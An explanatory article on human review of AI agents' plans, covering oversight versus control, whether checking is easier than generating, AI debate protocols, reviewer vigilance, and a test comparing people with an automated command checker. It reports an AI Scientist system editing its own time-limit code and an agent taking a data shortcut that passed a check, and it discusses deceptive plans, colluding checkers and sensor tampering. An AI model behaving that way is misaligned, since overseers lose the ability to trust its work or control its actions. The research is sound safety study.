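# Human review of AI plans before execution: decision authority, the limits of checking, and audit trails

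## How people review an AI system's plan before it acts

In human review of AI plans, a person reads what an AI system plans to do and permits, changes or refuses it before the system acts. This is one of the most common safeguards for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a database. People in the field call the arrangement a "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to aviation, where an operator has to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise the consequential act; and to machine learning, where human responses serve as training data. Someone who approves an agent's plan today has all three jobs, and is usually also the user who wanted the work done.

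An AI agent can write a long plan in seconds and may draw on more knowledge of the software involved than the reviewer has. Whether the reviewer's approval still protects anyone depends a good deal on what the reviewer sees and when.

### From a goal to a result

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as a large language model joined to an "action layer". The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model interprets it and breaks it into a plan of steps. The action layer carries out the steps with tools, stored memory and outside services. The user gets back an output and a trace, which is a step-by-step account of what the agent did. Agents often revise the plan partway through, for instance when a tool returns an error. So unlike a driver who relies on a seatbelt, the user delegates the judgement about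 how to do the work as well as the work itself.

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. The gap can arise during planning, if the model misreads the request or guesses a missing fact incorrectly. It can also arise during execution, even if the plan is good. When Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system meant to run research from idea to written paper, some experiments ran past the time limit. The system tried to edit the code that set the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

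A less obvious case comes from a computational biology laboratory where the two researchers did fieldwork. The lab asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average the speeds of each fly and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group mean, so the final numbers passed the lab's check, and the team found the shortcut only when it went back through the agent's working. Approving a plan that read "average per fly, then across flies" would not have prevented the error, because the plan itself would have been correct.

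### An invented example: moving a clinic's appointments

The following case is invented. A medical practice in New York has a main clinic and a smaller branch. Its manager asks an agent to move the appointment records to a new database, and the agent proposes this plan:

1. List every table in the old database.
2. Make a backup.
3. Create matching tables in the new database.
4. Copy the patient list.
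5. Copy the lists of doctors and rooms.
6. Copy the appointments.
7. Convert all appointment times from UTC, the world reference time, to New York time.
8. Copy the settings for text-message reminders.
9. Check that both databases hold the same number of records.
10. Connect the booking website to the new database.
11. Switch on the reminders.
12. Delete the old database.

Step 7 relies on an assumption stated in the plan, that the old database stores all times in UTC. This is true for the main clinic, but staff at the branch, which joined the practice later, have always entered local time. In winter, the conversion moves a 2 p.m. branch appointment to 9 a.m. The check in step 9 still passes because no records are missing, and patients get reminders to arrive five hours early.

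### A pipeline with separate stages

The clinic's agent plans, judges its own plan and acts. Eric Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model*, from early 2023, is the fullest early proposal for dividing up that work. He argued that for large, consequential tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug, people should avoid a "unitary agent", a single system that both plans and acts. They should instead organise many AI systems into an "open agency", modelled on the way human institutions already run big projects. He thought a unitary agent could be fine for driving a car or playing a board game.

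The pipeline starts when a person states a goal, perhaps with a budget and a few precedents. Several generative models (systems that produce text or designs on request) each write a plan for it, most of which are meant to be discarded. Separate critic models then compare the plans and look for faults. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler has humans choose the plan, with AI advisers to point out problems and trade-offs. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small increments, each with a defined task, a schedule and limited resources. Monitoring systems assess the results, and these assessments guide revisions to the plan. The last stage is recordkeeping, and the 2023 essay lists reporting and auditing among the jobs that should stay separate from planning and acting, but it does not specify what a record should contain.

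In the clinic's case, three models might propose three migrations, only one of which converts the times branch by branch. A critic comparing the plans can flag that they treat the time column differently. The manager then knows where to look, even if none of the models can identify the right plan. If all three plans rest on the same assumption about UTC, the critic has no difference to flag.

Drexler claims that separating planning from execution eases several old worries in AI safety. One is corrigibility, meaning whether people can correct a system's goals. An agent with its own goal may defend it, whereas a planning model receives its goal as a prompt, which people can rewrite. Another worry is that a unitary agent may keep its plan hidden inside its network. In the pipeline, the planner has to output its plan so that a different system can carry it out, and people can reject any plan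 that is badly explained. Tasks with limits on time and money also give a system less reason to gather power. None of this depends on keeping the models weak, since a very capable model could fill any of the roles. In a separate comment, Drexler added that people's ability to interpret a proposal matters more than their understanding of the process that produced it.

That comment is important for plan review because it implies that a person can judge a plan without understanding the planner. Critics of the essay replied that a plan can read well and still be deceptive, so reviewers also need evidence about what the model was computing internally as it wrote the plan.

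They also doubted that a pipeline is easier to correct than a unitary agent. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all consist of many members with separate roles, and all are notoriously hard to redirect. People can also impose budgets and deadlines on a unitary agent, not just on a pipeline. The later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, replies that plans can include plans for their own revision, and that critics and monitors compete with the planners, which makes collusion difficult. This seems a fair answer to the fear that the parts will conspire. It is a weaker answer to institutional inertia, which needs no conspiracy and affects companies even though they also have procedures for revising their plans. Both essays rely on concepts and analogy rather than experiments, and it is hard to see how a pipeline stays correctable unless some person can stop it and replace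 its parts.

The choice stage also gives the system little information about what the person wants. Picking one of *N* plans supplies at most log₂ *N* bits, which is two bits for four plans and about 32 bits for four billion, while a detailed plan runs to thousands of bytes. A manager who writes "the branch keeps local time" tells the system far more than one who picks option B, so a reviewer needs a way to send a plan back with comments.

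### Where a person can step in

A pipeline also leaves open what exactly the person approves, and how often.

*Approving a plan* means reading all twelve steps before any of them has run, as in the "plan modes" of coding tools. Mistakes are easiest to fix at this stage because the reviewer only has to change a sentence. But a plan is a forecast of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat it as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later behaviour, which the fly case shows to be risky. Passi and Singh group plan revision under "steering", together with setting permissions and supplying context before the agent starts. Steering takes effort, and the biology lab argued over how much of the scientific method to write into its instructions. A sparse prompt left the agent to guess, but writing a full one meant the lab did much of the agent's thinking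 for it.

*Approving single actions* uses an approval gate, a point where execution stops until someone permits the next action. The reviewer sees the actual command rather than relying on a description of it, but commands arrive one at a time, without an explanation of their purpose. The command for step 7 would be valid but contain nothing about the branch.

*Watching execution* means letting the agent run and interrupting it if something looks wrong. The commands and changing plans come quickly and are hard to interpret, and the person has limited time to do so because the agent is still acting.

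*Reviewing the result* removes the time pressure and lets a reviewer check the result against outside facts, for example by phoning the branch to ask when its 2 p.m. patient is due. By then, though, patients may already have missed appointments. The records can also be long even for small jobs. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages while working on this trivia question, and the log came to 7,230 words.

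### Oversight and control

People usually call all of this "oversight". Mitchell and colleagues define it to include monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding, and the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, uses the word about as broadly. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think using the word this loosely lets companies claim more safety than they have, and they separate two things.

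Control, in their terms, is operational. It happens before or while the system runs and aims to prevent failure. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or happens after the system has run, and it mostly works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving firms a reason to avoid the next one. A permission setting that stops the clinic's agent from deleting the old database and a manager's power to refuse step 12 are both control, while an audit of the branch's appointments a month later is oversight. Oversight can help prevent harm only if it leads to control at some point. Testers who attack a system before release may find a flaw, for example, but somebody still has to block or fix it.

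Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary between oversight and control is blurry. A factory line where human inspectors reject bad products can be described as an automated line under human oversight or as a single system that includes human control. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, provided that management documents how the supervision works and which risks it addresses. A person who watches a system live and steps in when needed also falls somewhere between oversight and control.

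The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of supervision fail under different conditions. Control by a person fails when harm happens faster than the person can understand and react. No human can supervise a car's fuel injection in real time, so engineers build the limits into the machine. Repair afterwards fails when nobody can reverse the action. A bank can often undo a fraudulent transfer, but the clinic cannot undo a missed appointment. Neither works if the reviewer cannot recognise an error.

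Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of how well review works, which multiplies three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the clinic's manager reads half of the agent's plans, notices 60% of the faulty ones among them, and gets 90% of those corrected. Review then fixes about a quarter of all faulty plans (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27), assuming the manager is as likely to read a faulty plan as a sound one. A person whose job is only to approve decisions the system has already made provides what they call a "veneer of human oversight".

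### What makes review meaningful

Passi and Singh name four conditions for a reviewer's approval to be more than a formality: adequate knowledge, sufficient observation, meaningful control and timely intervention.

Reviewers need to know what the system can do, where it tends to fail and which parts of the work deserve attention. They also need to know the task itself. The clinic's manager should know that agents fill gaps in their information with guesses, and someone has to know that the branch keeps local time. The receptionist there knows this, but the IT contractor who approves the plan may not, and reading step 7 more slowly would not reveal it.

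Observation means being able to see and interpret the intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the output. More data doesn't guarantee this. The lead researcher in the fly lab relied on a simple plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should swing in opposite phase. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis is wrong. He also described an error that such a plot can miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. The clinic's shifted appointments are a similar error. Comparing five branch appointments with the branch's paper diary would expose the shift, which a count of 40,000 matching records would miss.

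One condition of review is control, the power to direct the agent by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation for certain actions and forbidding others. A manager who can only click "approve" or "reject" has little control. If step 7 of the migration plan is faulty, the manager must either approve the whole plan or reject it.

Timely intervention means pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent before errors compound. It depends on the other three conditions, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. Yet in the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh explain this partly by the fact that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. Their detailed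 cases come from a single laboratory, and the wider evidence is patchy too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes most earlier research as either controlled tests on artificial checking tasks or purely conceptual argument.

The clinic's case shows how quickly an error can become harder to fix. Before step 7, one sentence in the plan can fix it. Between steps 7 and 10, the agent can convert the branch's times again from the backup. After step 10, patients and staff begin to enter new bookings, at the correct times, into the same table. Moving every branch appointment five hours later would then correct the old bookings but make the new ones wrong.

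## Theory: is checking a plan easier than making one?

The clinic's manager could not have written the migration plan, and many people who hand work to an agent are in the same position. Their approval protects anyone only if a person can check a plan without being able to make it. Few people dispute that many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. If planning is one of them, a person with limited time can catch a bad plan from a planner who knows more. But the claim is harder to defend for planning, and harder still when the checker is a busy human.

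### Problems that are easy to check

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, illustrates the general claim with factoring. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible. But a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second, just by multiplying.

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, extends the idea to ordinary work. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* lists "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of his five reasons for optimism. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* uses the example of a large body of AI-written code. People miss many bugs when they read code, but if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can decide fairly easily whether it is one.

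Computer scientists have a precise version of this question. Suppose a courier must leave a depot, visit 20 addresses and return, and wants to know whether any route is at most 100 kilometres long. The addresses can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways (20 factorial), and a computer trying a billion a second would need 77 years. Clever methods are far faster for 20 addresses, but the worst-case work for every known method grows extremely fast as addresses are added. To check a proposed route, a person only has to cross off the 20 addresses, add up 21 distances and compare the total with 100 kilometres.

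The class NP consists of yes/no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The courier's certificate is the route. The class P consists of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

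The definition covers only the answer "yes". If no route of 100 kilometres exists, no known form of certificate for that fact is always short. The same difficulty arises when an agent offers a 97-kilometre route and says it is the shortest. A 96-kilometre route would refute the claim, but failing to find one proves little.

### Why plans are harder to check

The courier asks whether some route has a given property, whereas the reviewer of a plan asks whether the result is acceptable for every event that may occur. A short list of good outcomes can't confirm the plan, because a single bad event would refute it. Suppose 30 things could each go one of two ways during the clinic's migration, such as whether a patient books while the copying runs, whether the network drops, and whether a branch keeps its own time. That makes more than a billion combinations, and although most of them are harmless,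 the reviewer has to know which ones are not.

Whether a plan is "acceptable" is harder to check, because often nobody can write down the test. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) separates closed-world tasks, such as chess, where the rules and the standard of success exist in advance, from open-world tasks. In open-world tasks, somebody still has to settle what the request means, which evidence counts, which methods are allowed and who may authorise the result. The paper's example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." An agent can find the best flight and still do the wrong thing if it relied on an outdated travel policy or bought an international ticket without the required manager's approval.

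Armesto and Kolb propose writing down the limits on what the agent may do alone. The agent might act alone on domestic trips in the same cabin with a fare difference of at most 200, and ask in all other cases. Software can enforce such a rule, but it cannot determine whether 200 is a sensible cap or whether the traveller would rather skip the meeting. Armesto and Kolb also point out that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden plan. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid doing both for the same payment. A reviewer who approves each step separately would miss the violation. Their framework is conceptual, and they only hypothesize that it works better than giving the agent more time to search.

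The clinic's record count was also a written test, but it did not measure what the practice wanted. The checker needs only the route and distances to check the courier's plan. Whether the migration plan works depends on the branch's habits, which the plan leaves out.

### Asking questions of a stronger prover

A weak checker can do better by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls, and a friend tells him one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can reasonably be confident that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

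In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a verifier with limited time asks questions that would probably expose a false one. By a 1992 theorem, such verifiers can check answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers think, much more.

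The theorem does not carry over directly to the review of AI. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains that the classical protocols assume someone has specified the whole computation mathematically. A question like "would patients mind this?" is more like a black box, which people can consult but cannot write out. Complexity theorists say that a result "relativizes" if it still holds when such a box is added, and the theorem about a single prover does not relativize.

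A human verifier also makes mistakes, and *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes this in its model. In its example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. How well random checks work depends on how common the fault is. In a list of 40,000 appointments, a random sample of 29 will almost certainly miss a single wrong time. If a tenth of the times are wrong, the same sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling therefore suits unintentional, systematic errors like the clinic's, but is nearly useless against a planner that hides one fault.

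Each added check is also another chance to wrongly reject a true claim. Suppose that in each round there is a 98% chance that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly. Over 30 rounds, the guaranteed minimum chance that a true claim passes falls to about 55% (0.98³⁰).

Several small checks can still work better than one big one. To test a claimed product of two large matrices, which are grids of numbers, a reviewer can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes much less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication. A wrong product has at most a one-half chance of passing one such test, and at most about a 3% chance of passing five. Zhang and colleagues show that five small tests can meet error targets that direct multiplication misses for the same total effort. But they assumed the figures for human effort, and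 their simulations used a language model in place of the person.

### Debate between two systems

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that even an expert would find it very hard to judge an AI agent's full output directly. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed giving the judge two AI systems that argue against each other, and compared this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program plays the best reply and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score.

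Their mathematical version replaces the human judge with an algorithm *H*, which runs in polynomial time and returns true or false. Alice argues for "true" and Bob for "false". What the judge can decide about a question *q* depends on how many turns the debaters get:

| What the judge receives | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | *H(q)* | P |
| An answer *x* from Alice | There is an *x* such that *H(q, x)* | NP |
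| Alice's answer *x* and Bob's objection *y* | There is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H(q, x, y)* | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of alternating turns | There is … for every … there is … | PSPACE |

The row with one objection has the form of plan review, where the claim is that some plan gives an acceptable result for every event. The judge does not have to check every event, because Bob has an incentive to find a bad one. In the clinic's case, Alice presents the twelve steps, Bob replies that the branch enters local time, and the manager makes one phone call to check.

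Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how longer debates work. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes up to one million, which is one too many. She has to give a figure for each half of the range, and says 41,538 up to 500,000 and 36,961 above that. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob points to the upper half. Alice divides that half again, Bob picks again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test whether that number is prime.

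The judge may not need to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the disputed value and the two values it depends on. That is log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a computation of *s* steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Unlike the theorem about single provers, the debate result relativizes, so it still holds when the judge has to consult a black box such as human opinion.

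All of this depends on Bob's ability to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they call this an empirical question for any given setting. Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the original scheme, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduced this to a polynomial number.

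A harder problem remained, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls "obfuscated arguments". Alice can break a false claim into many smaller ones so that only one is false and neither debater can tell which. For example, she might say that a huge number has no prime factor ending in 7, then make a separate claim for each range of possible factors. Bob knows that one of these claims may be false, but he would have to factor the number to find it. In the proposed remedy, Bob gives a probability for each smaller claim, so he does not have to name the false one.

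Debate also requires at least one of the two systems to be honest, but oversight matters most when people are unsure whether they can trust any system. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses a single prover. Because the prover is software, the verifier can return it to an earlier point and ask it something else, so it cannot adapt its answers to questions it has already been asked. What a judge can certify also differs from what a system will learn, so *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for putting learning at the centre of the theory, despite the appeal of the PSPACE result.

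### What a human judge may get wrong

The algorithm *H* never errs, tires or takes sides. Irving and colleagues devoted much of their paper to ways in which a person differs from it, and their worries amount to a list of assumptions:

- The judge follows the argument even when it contradicts a prior belief. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. A manager who is sure that the whole practice uses one system may wave Bob's objection away.
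- The judge can check a step that contains unfamiliar concepts. In a proof thousands of pages long, Alice might say that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters can narrow this down to one inference, but the judge may not know what half the words in it mean.
- The judge can keep track of the debate. In theory it is enough to see a few statements at a time, as with an amateur who checks each move of a Go game against the rules. Irving and colleagues suspect that people restricted in this way would make more errors.
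- A single line of argument settles the question. Many decisions require weighing several kinds of evidence, and it is not clear that attacking one item at a time leads to the right total.
- The judge's opinion settles down. If each new statement still swings it at the end, the winner is whoever spoke last.
- The debaters cannot manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous.

The judge also needs some fact that neither debater can fake. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. Debating the branch's appointment times is useless for the same reason if the manager cannot reach the branch. Researchers have since tested some of the assumptions in trials with human judges.

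### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people cannot check the AI plans that would matter most. His *AGI Ruin* (2022; MIRI's copy) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, several of which concern review. He argues that a smarter system searches among options people never consider, and that its outputs take effect through a world nobody fully understands. If its plan achieves something people cannot achieve today, he argues, the plan must rely on facts they do not know, so they cannot work out all its results. Someone in the thirteenth century, he writes, could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold.

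The air conditioner example also exposes a gap in the argument, because people often accept things that pass a test without knowing why they work. The medieval reader could build the machine, switch it on and hold a hand in front of it. Similarly, someone can check the courier's route without knowing how anyone found it. Judging a plan acceptable requires much less than understanding all its effects. But a trial helps only if the plan allows one and the harm would show up during it. Yudkowsky adds that a system aware of its situation can choose outputs that deceive its reviewers. His argument is strongest for plans that nobody can try out or undo, which are also the plans for which people most want approval in advance.

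Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Yudkowsky had also warned that AI systems set to check each other may strike a deal. Christiano answered that developers don't need to rely on the systems' motives, since training can select for systems that raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals.

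Christiano's evidence is experience in fields where makers eventually see whether a device works, and he gave no worked cases. In the same post, he lists problems that better support Yudkowsky's side. Some bad actions may have no consequences that people can recognise for many years, and an AI might tamper with its sensors in ways that people would not spot even after very long study. Both men therefore agree that there can be plans people cannot check, but Christiano expects AI to do a lot of useful, checkable work before it becomes dangerous enough for those plans to decide the outcome.

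John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general principle. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that people take the intuition from NP problems, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write in one line, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

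Commenters replied that a customer can refuse a program that is too hard to follow and ask for a clearer one. Similarly, in another example from the thread, a product of two primes is easy to make and very hard to recognise from the number alone, but its maker can hand over the primes too. Asking for clarity or evidence seems to work well when the author is merely unclear, and it gives reviewers a reason to reject any plan that arrives without its evidence. It works less well against an author who wants to fool the reviewer, because such an author will write something that looks clear.

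On security, one commenter in the thread argued that a person can usually confirm a hole in a program once somebody points it out. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks when shown them. Another commenter objected that confirming each reported fault is different from knowing that none remain. A reviewer needs to know that none remain before approving a plan. The absence of further reports from the critic is reassuring only if the critic is able and willing to find the faults.

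In 2024 Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* applied the argument to everyday purchases. It says that most goods in his house turn out, on close study, to be bad in ways he had not known to look for. He cannot write down a test for which fridge best serves his long-term values. A mathematical proof would not help, because he could not tell whether it made the right assumptions about those values. Commenters objected that a buyer with little time only needs a fridge that improves life. They also objected that choosing a fridge is not a problem in the sense of complexity theory, since nobody can describe a computation that would answer it even given unlimited time. The first objection is fair, and it lowers the standard that a reviewer has to meet. The second supports Wentworth, because it means that theorems about NP and PSPACE cannot show that checking decisions of this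 kind is easier than making them.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing "easier" with "easy". If an expert needs a month to design a database migration and a day to check it, checking is far easier than designing, but a manager who has only ten minutes to check will still miss a fault in the design.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check

Mathematics in 2026 is the best case for the optimists. In September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the problem as whether the equations always have smooth solutions or can break down, or "blow up". Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians found a blowup. The search took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On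 the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). The company's model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to translate the proof into the language Lean and verify it.

In Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program checks that it does. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run this check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. The checker can be less capable than the prover, and the check works even if the prover is unreliable. A formal proof can also cover infinitely many cases at once, so "for every" questions may be answerable if someone has defined the cases exactly and a proof exists.

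People still have to check that the formal statement says what they meant. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as written, so it would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's proof establishes statements C and D in the official description of the problem, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. A reader could wrongly take the result to cover a fluid with no such force. People also have to check that "smooth" has its usual meaning in the Lean text and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. This takes expertise, but the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

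A checked proof may also leave people understanding little more than before. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and others, September 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that the race to solve famous problems harms their field. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Understanding also has a practical use for people who review plans. A manager who knows why a step is there can tell what to change when circumstances change, and a certificate of correctness does not provide that knowledge.

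Most plans have no equivalent of Lean because they concern a world that nobody has defined exactly. Software can check parts of them, for example that the clinic's backup comes before the deletion, or that no step touches the billing records. An engineer could even prove that if the old database stores a time in UTC, step 7 puts the matching New York time in the new one. The proof would be correct, but the branch's patients would still arrive five hours early because their appointments aren't stored in UTC. The proof would at least put the assumption in writing, so the manager could ask the branch about it.

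## Experiments on approving one action at a time

The judge in the debate theorems never gets tired, but a person at an approval gate may answer the same question hundreds of times a day, and the right answer is nearly always yes. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied people doing similar work in baggage screening, radiology and air-traffic control. Their findings suggest that people at approval gates will often miss actions they should reject, and several experiments in 2026 measured how often.

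### Why people miss rare faults

A reviewer can err by approving a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one, so two numbers are needed to measure a reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer blocks, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocks. A reviewer who blocks everything has a catch rate of 100% but is useless, because the false alarm rate is also 100%.

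People tend to miss more signals during a long watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research back to Norman Mackworth, who in 1948 had people watch for brief, occasional signals. Detection had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that a notice telling users to review each action carefully may be a weak main safeguard.

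Researchers still disagree about why catch rates fall. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell a signal from a non-signal, from their threshold, meaning how much evidence they want before they report a signal. A change in either could lower the catch rate, as could looking away or thinking about something else.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In the original experiment, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a large effect on people's threshold, meaning they wanted more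 evidence before reporting a target, but no reliable effect on sensitivity, their ability to recognise one. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies tended to report the biggest effects, so the pooled figure may be somewhat too high.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggest a simpler explanation. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the displays they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect in most of their analyses, though they still think rarity has some direct effect.

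A higher threshold is partly a sensible response to rarity. Suppose the clinic's agent asks its manager to approve 1,000 commands, one of which is dangerous. A manager who approves them all is right 999 times, while refusing 5% of the harmless ones would cause about 50 needless interruptions for a chance of stopping one bad command. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A manager who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback, which reinforces the habit of approving.

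In those experiments people searched for the target on their own, whereas an approver judges a machine's proposal. This adds automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, divide the resulting errors into omissions, where people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commissions, where they follow the machine's bad advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a test of both in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs for simulated patients. Compared with no computer support, correct alerts reduced missed prescribing errors by 38% to 47%, depending on the difficulty of the task. Incorrect support increased them by 25% to 33%. The students followed false alerts more than half the time.

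According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to monitor an automated system poorly when it is highly reliable. In one experiment, participants detected more failures when the automation failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term version of this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As a system becomes more capable, its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to take over, and so is least prepared when intervention is most important. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and add that experts also over-rely on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

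### A test with 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask the user by default before running a command. In "auto mode", a separate AI model checks commands instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that compared this checker with people.

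A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the checker's decisions on the same commands.

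The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The checker blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the checker allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
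| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

The drop looks like a vigilance decrement or habituation, the decline in attention that follows many similar and mostly harmless requests. But some of it could reflect who was in the late group, since testers who had already got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor timed the swap.

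Fatigue also can't explain why testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, when people in Wolfe's experiment missed only 30% of rare targets. One likely reason for the difference is that people in a visual search experiment know what they are looking for. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish and hadn't been told to look out for a dangerous command, as is true of most people who see a permission prompt.

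### What a person adds to a checker

One option is to run a command only if both the checker and the person allow it. On Anthropic's figures, this would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The checker alone would have blocked 937, so adding the person raises the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

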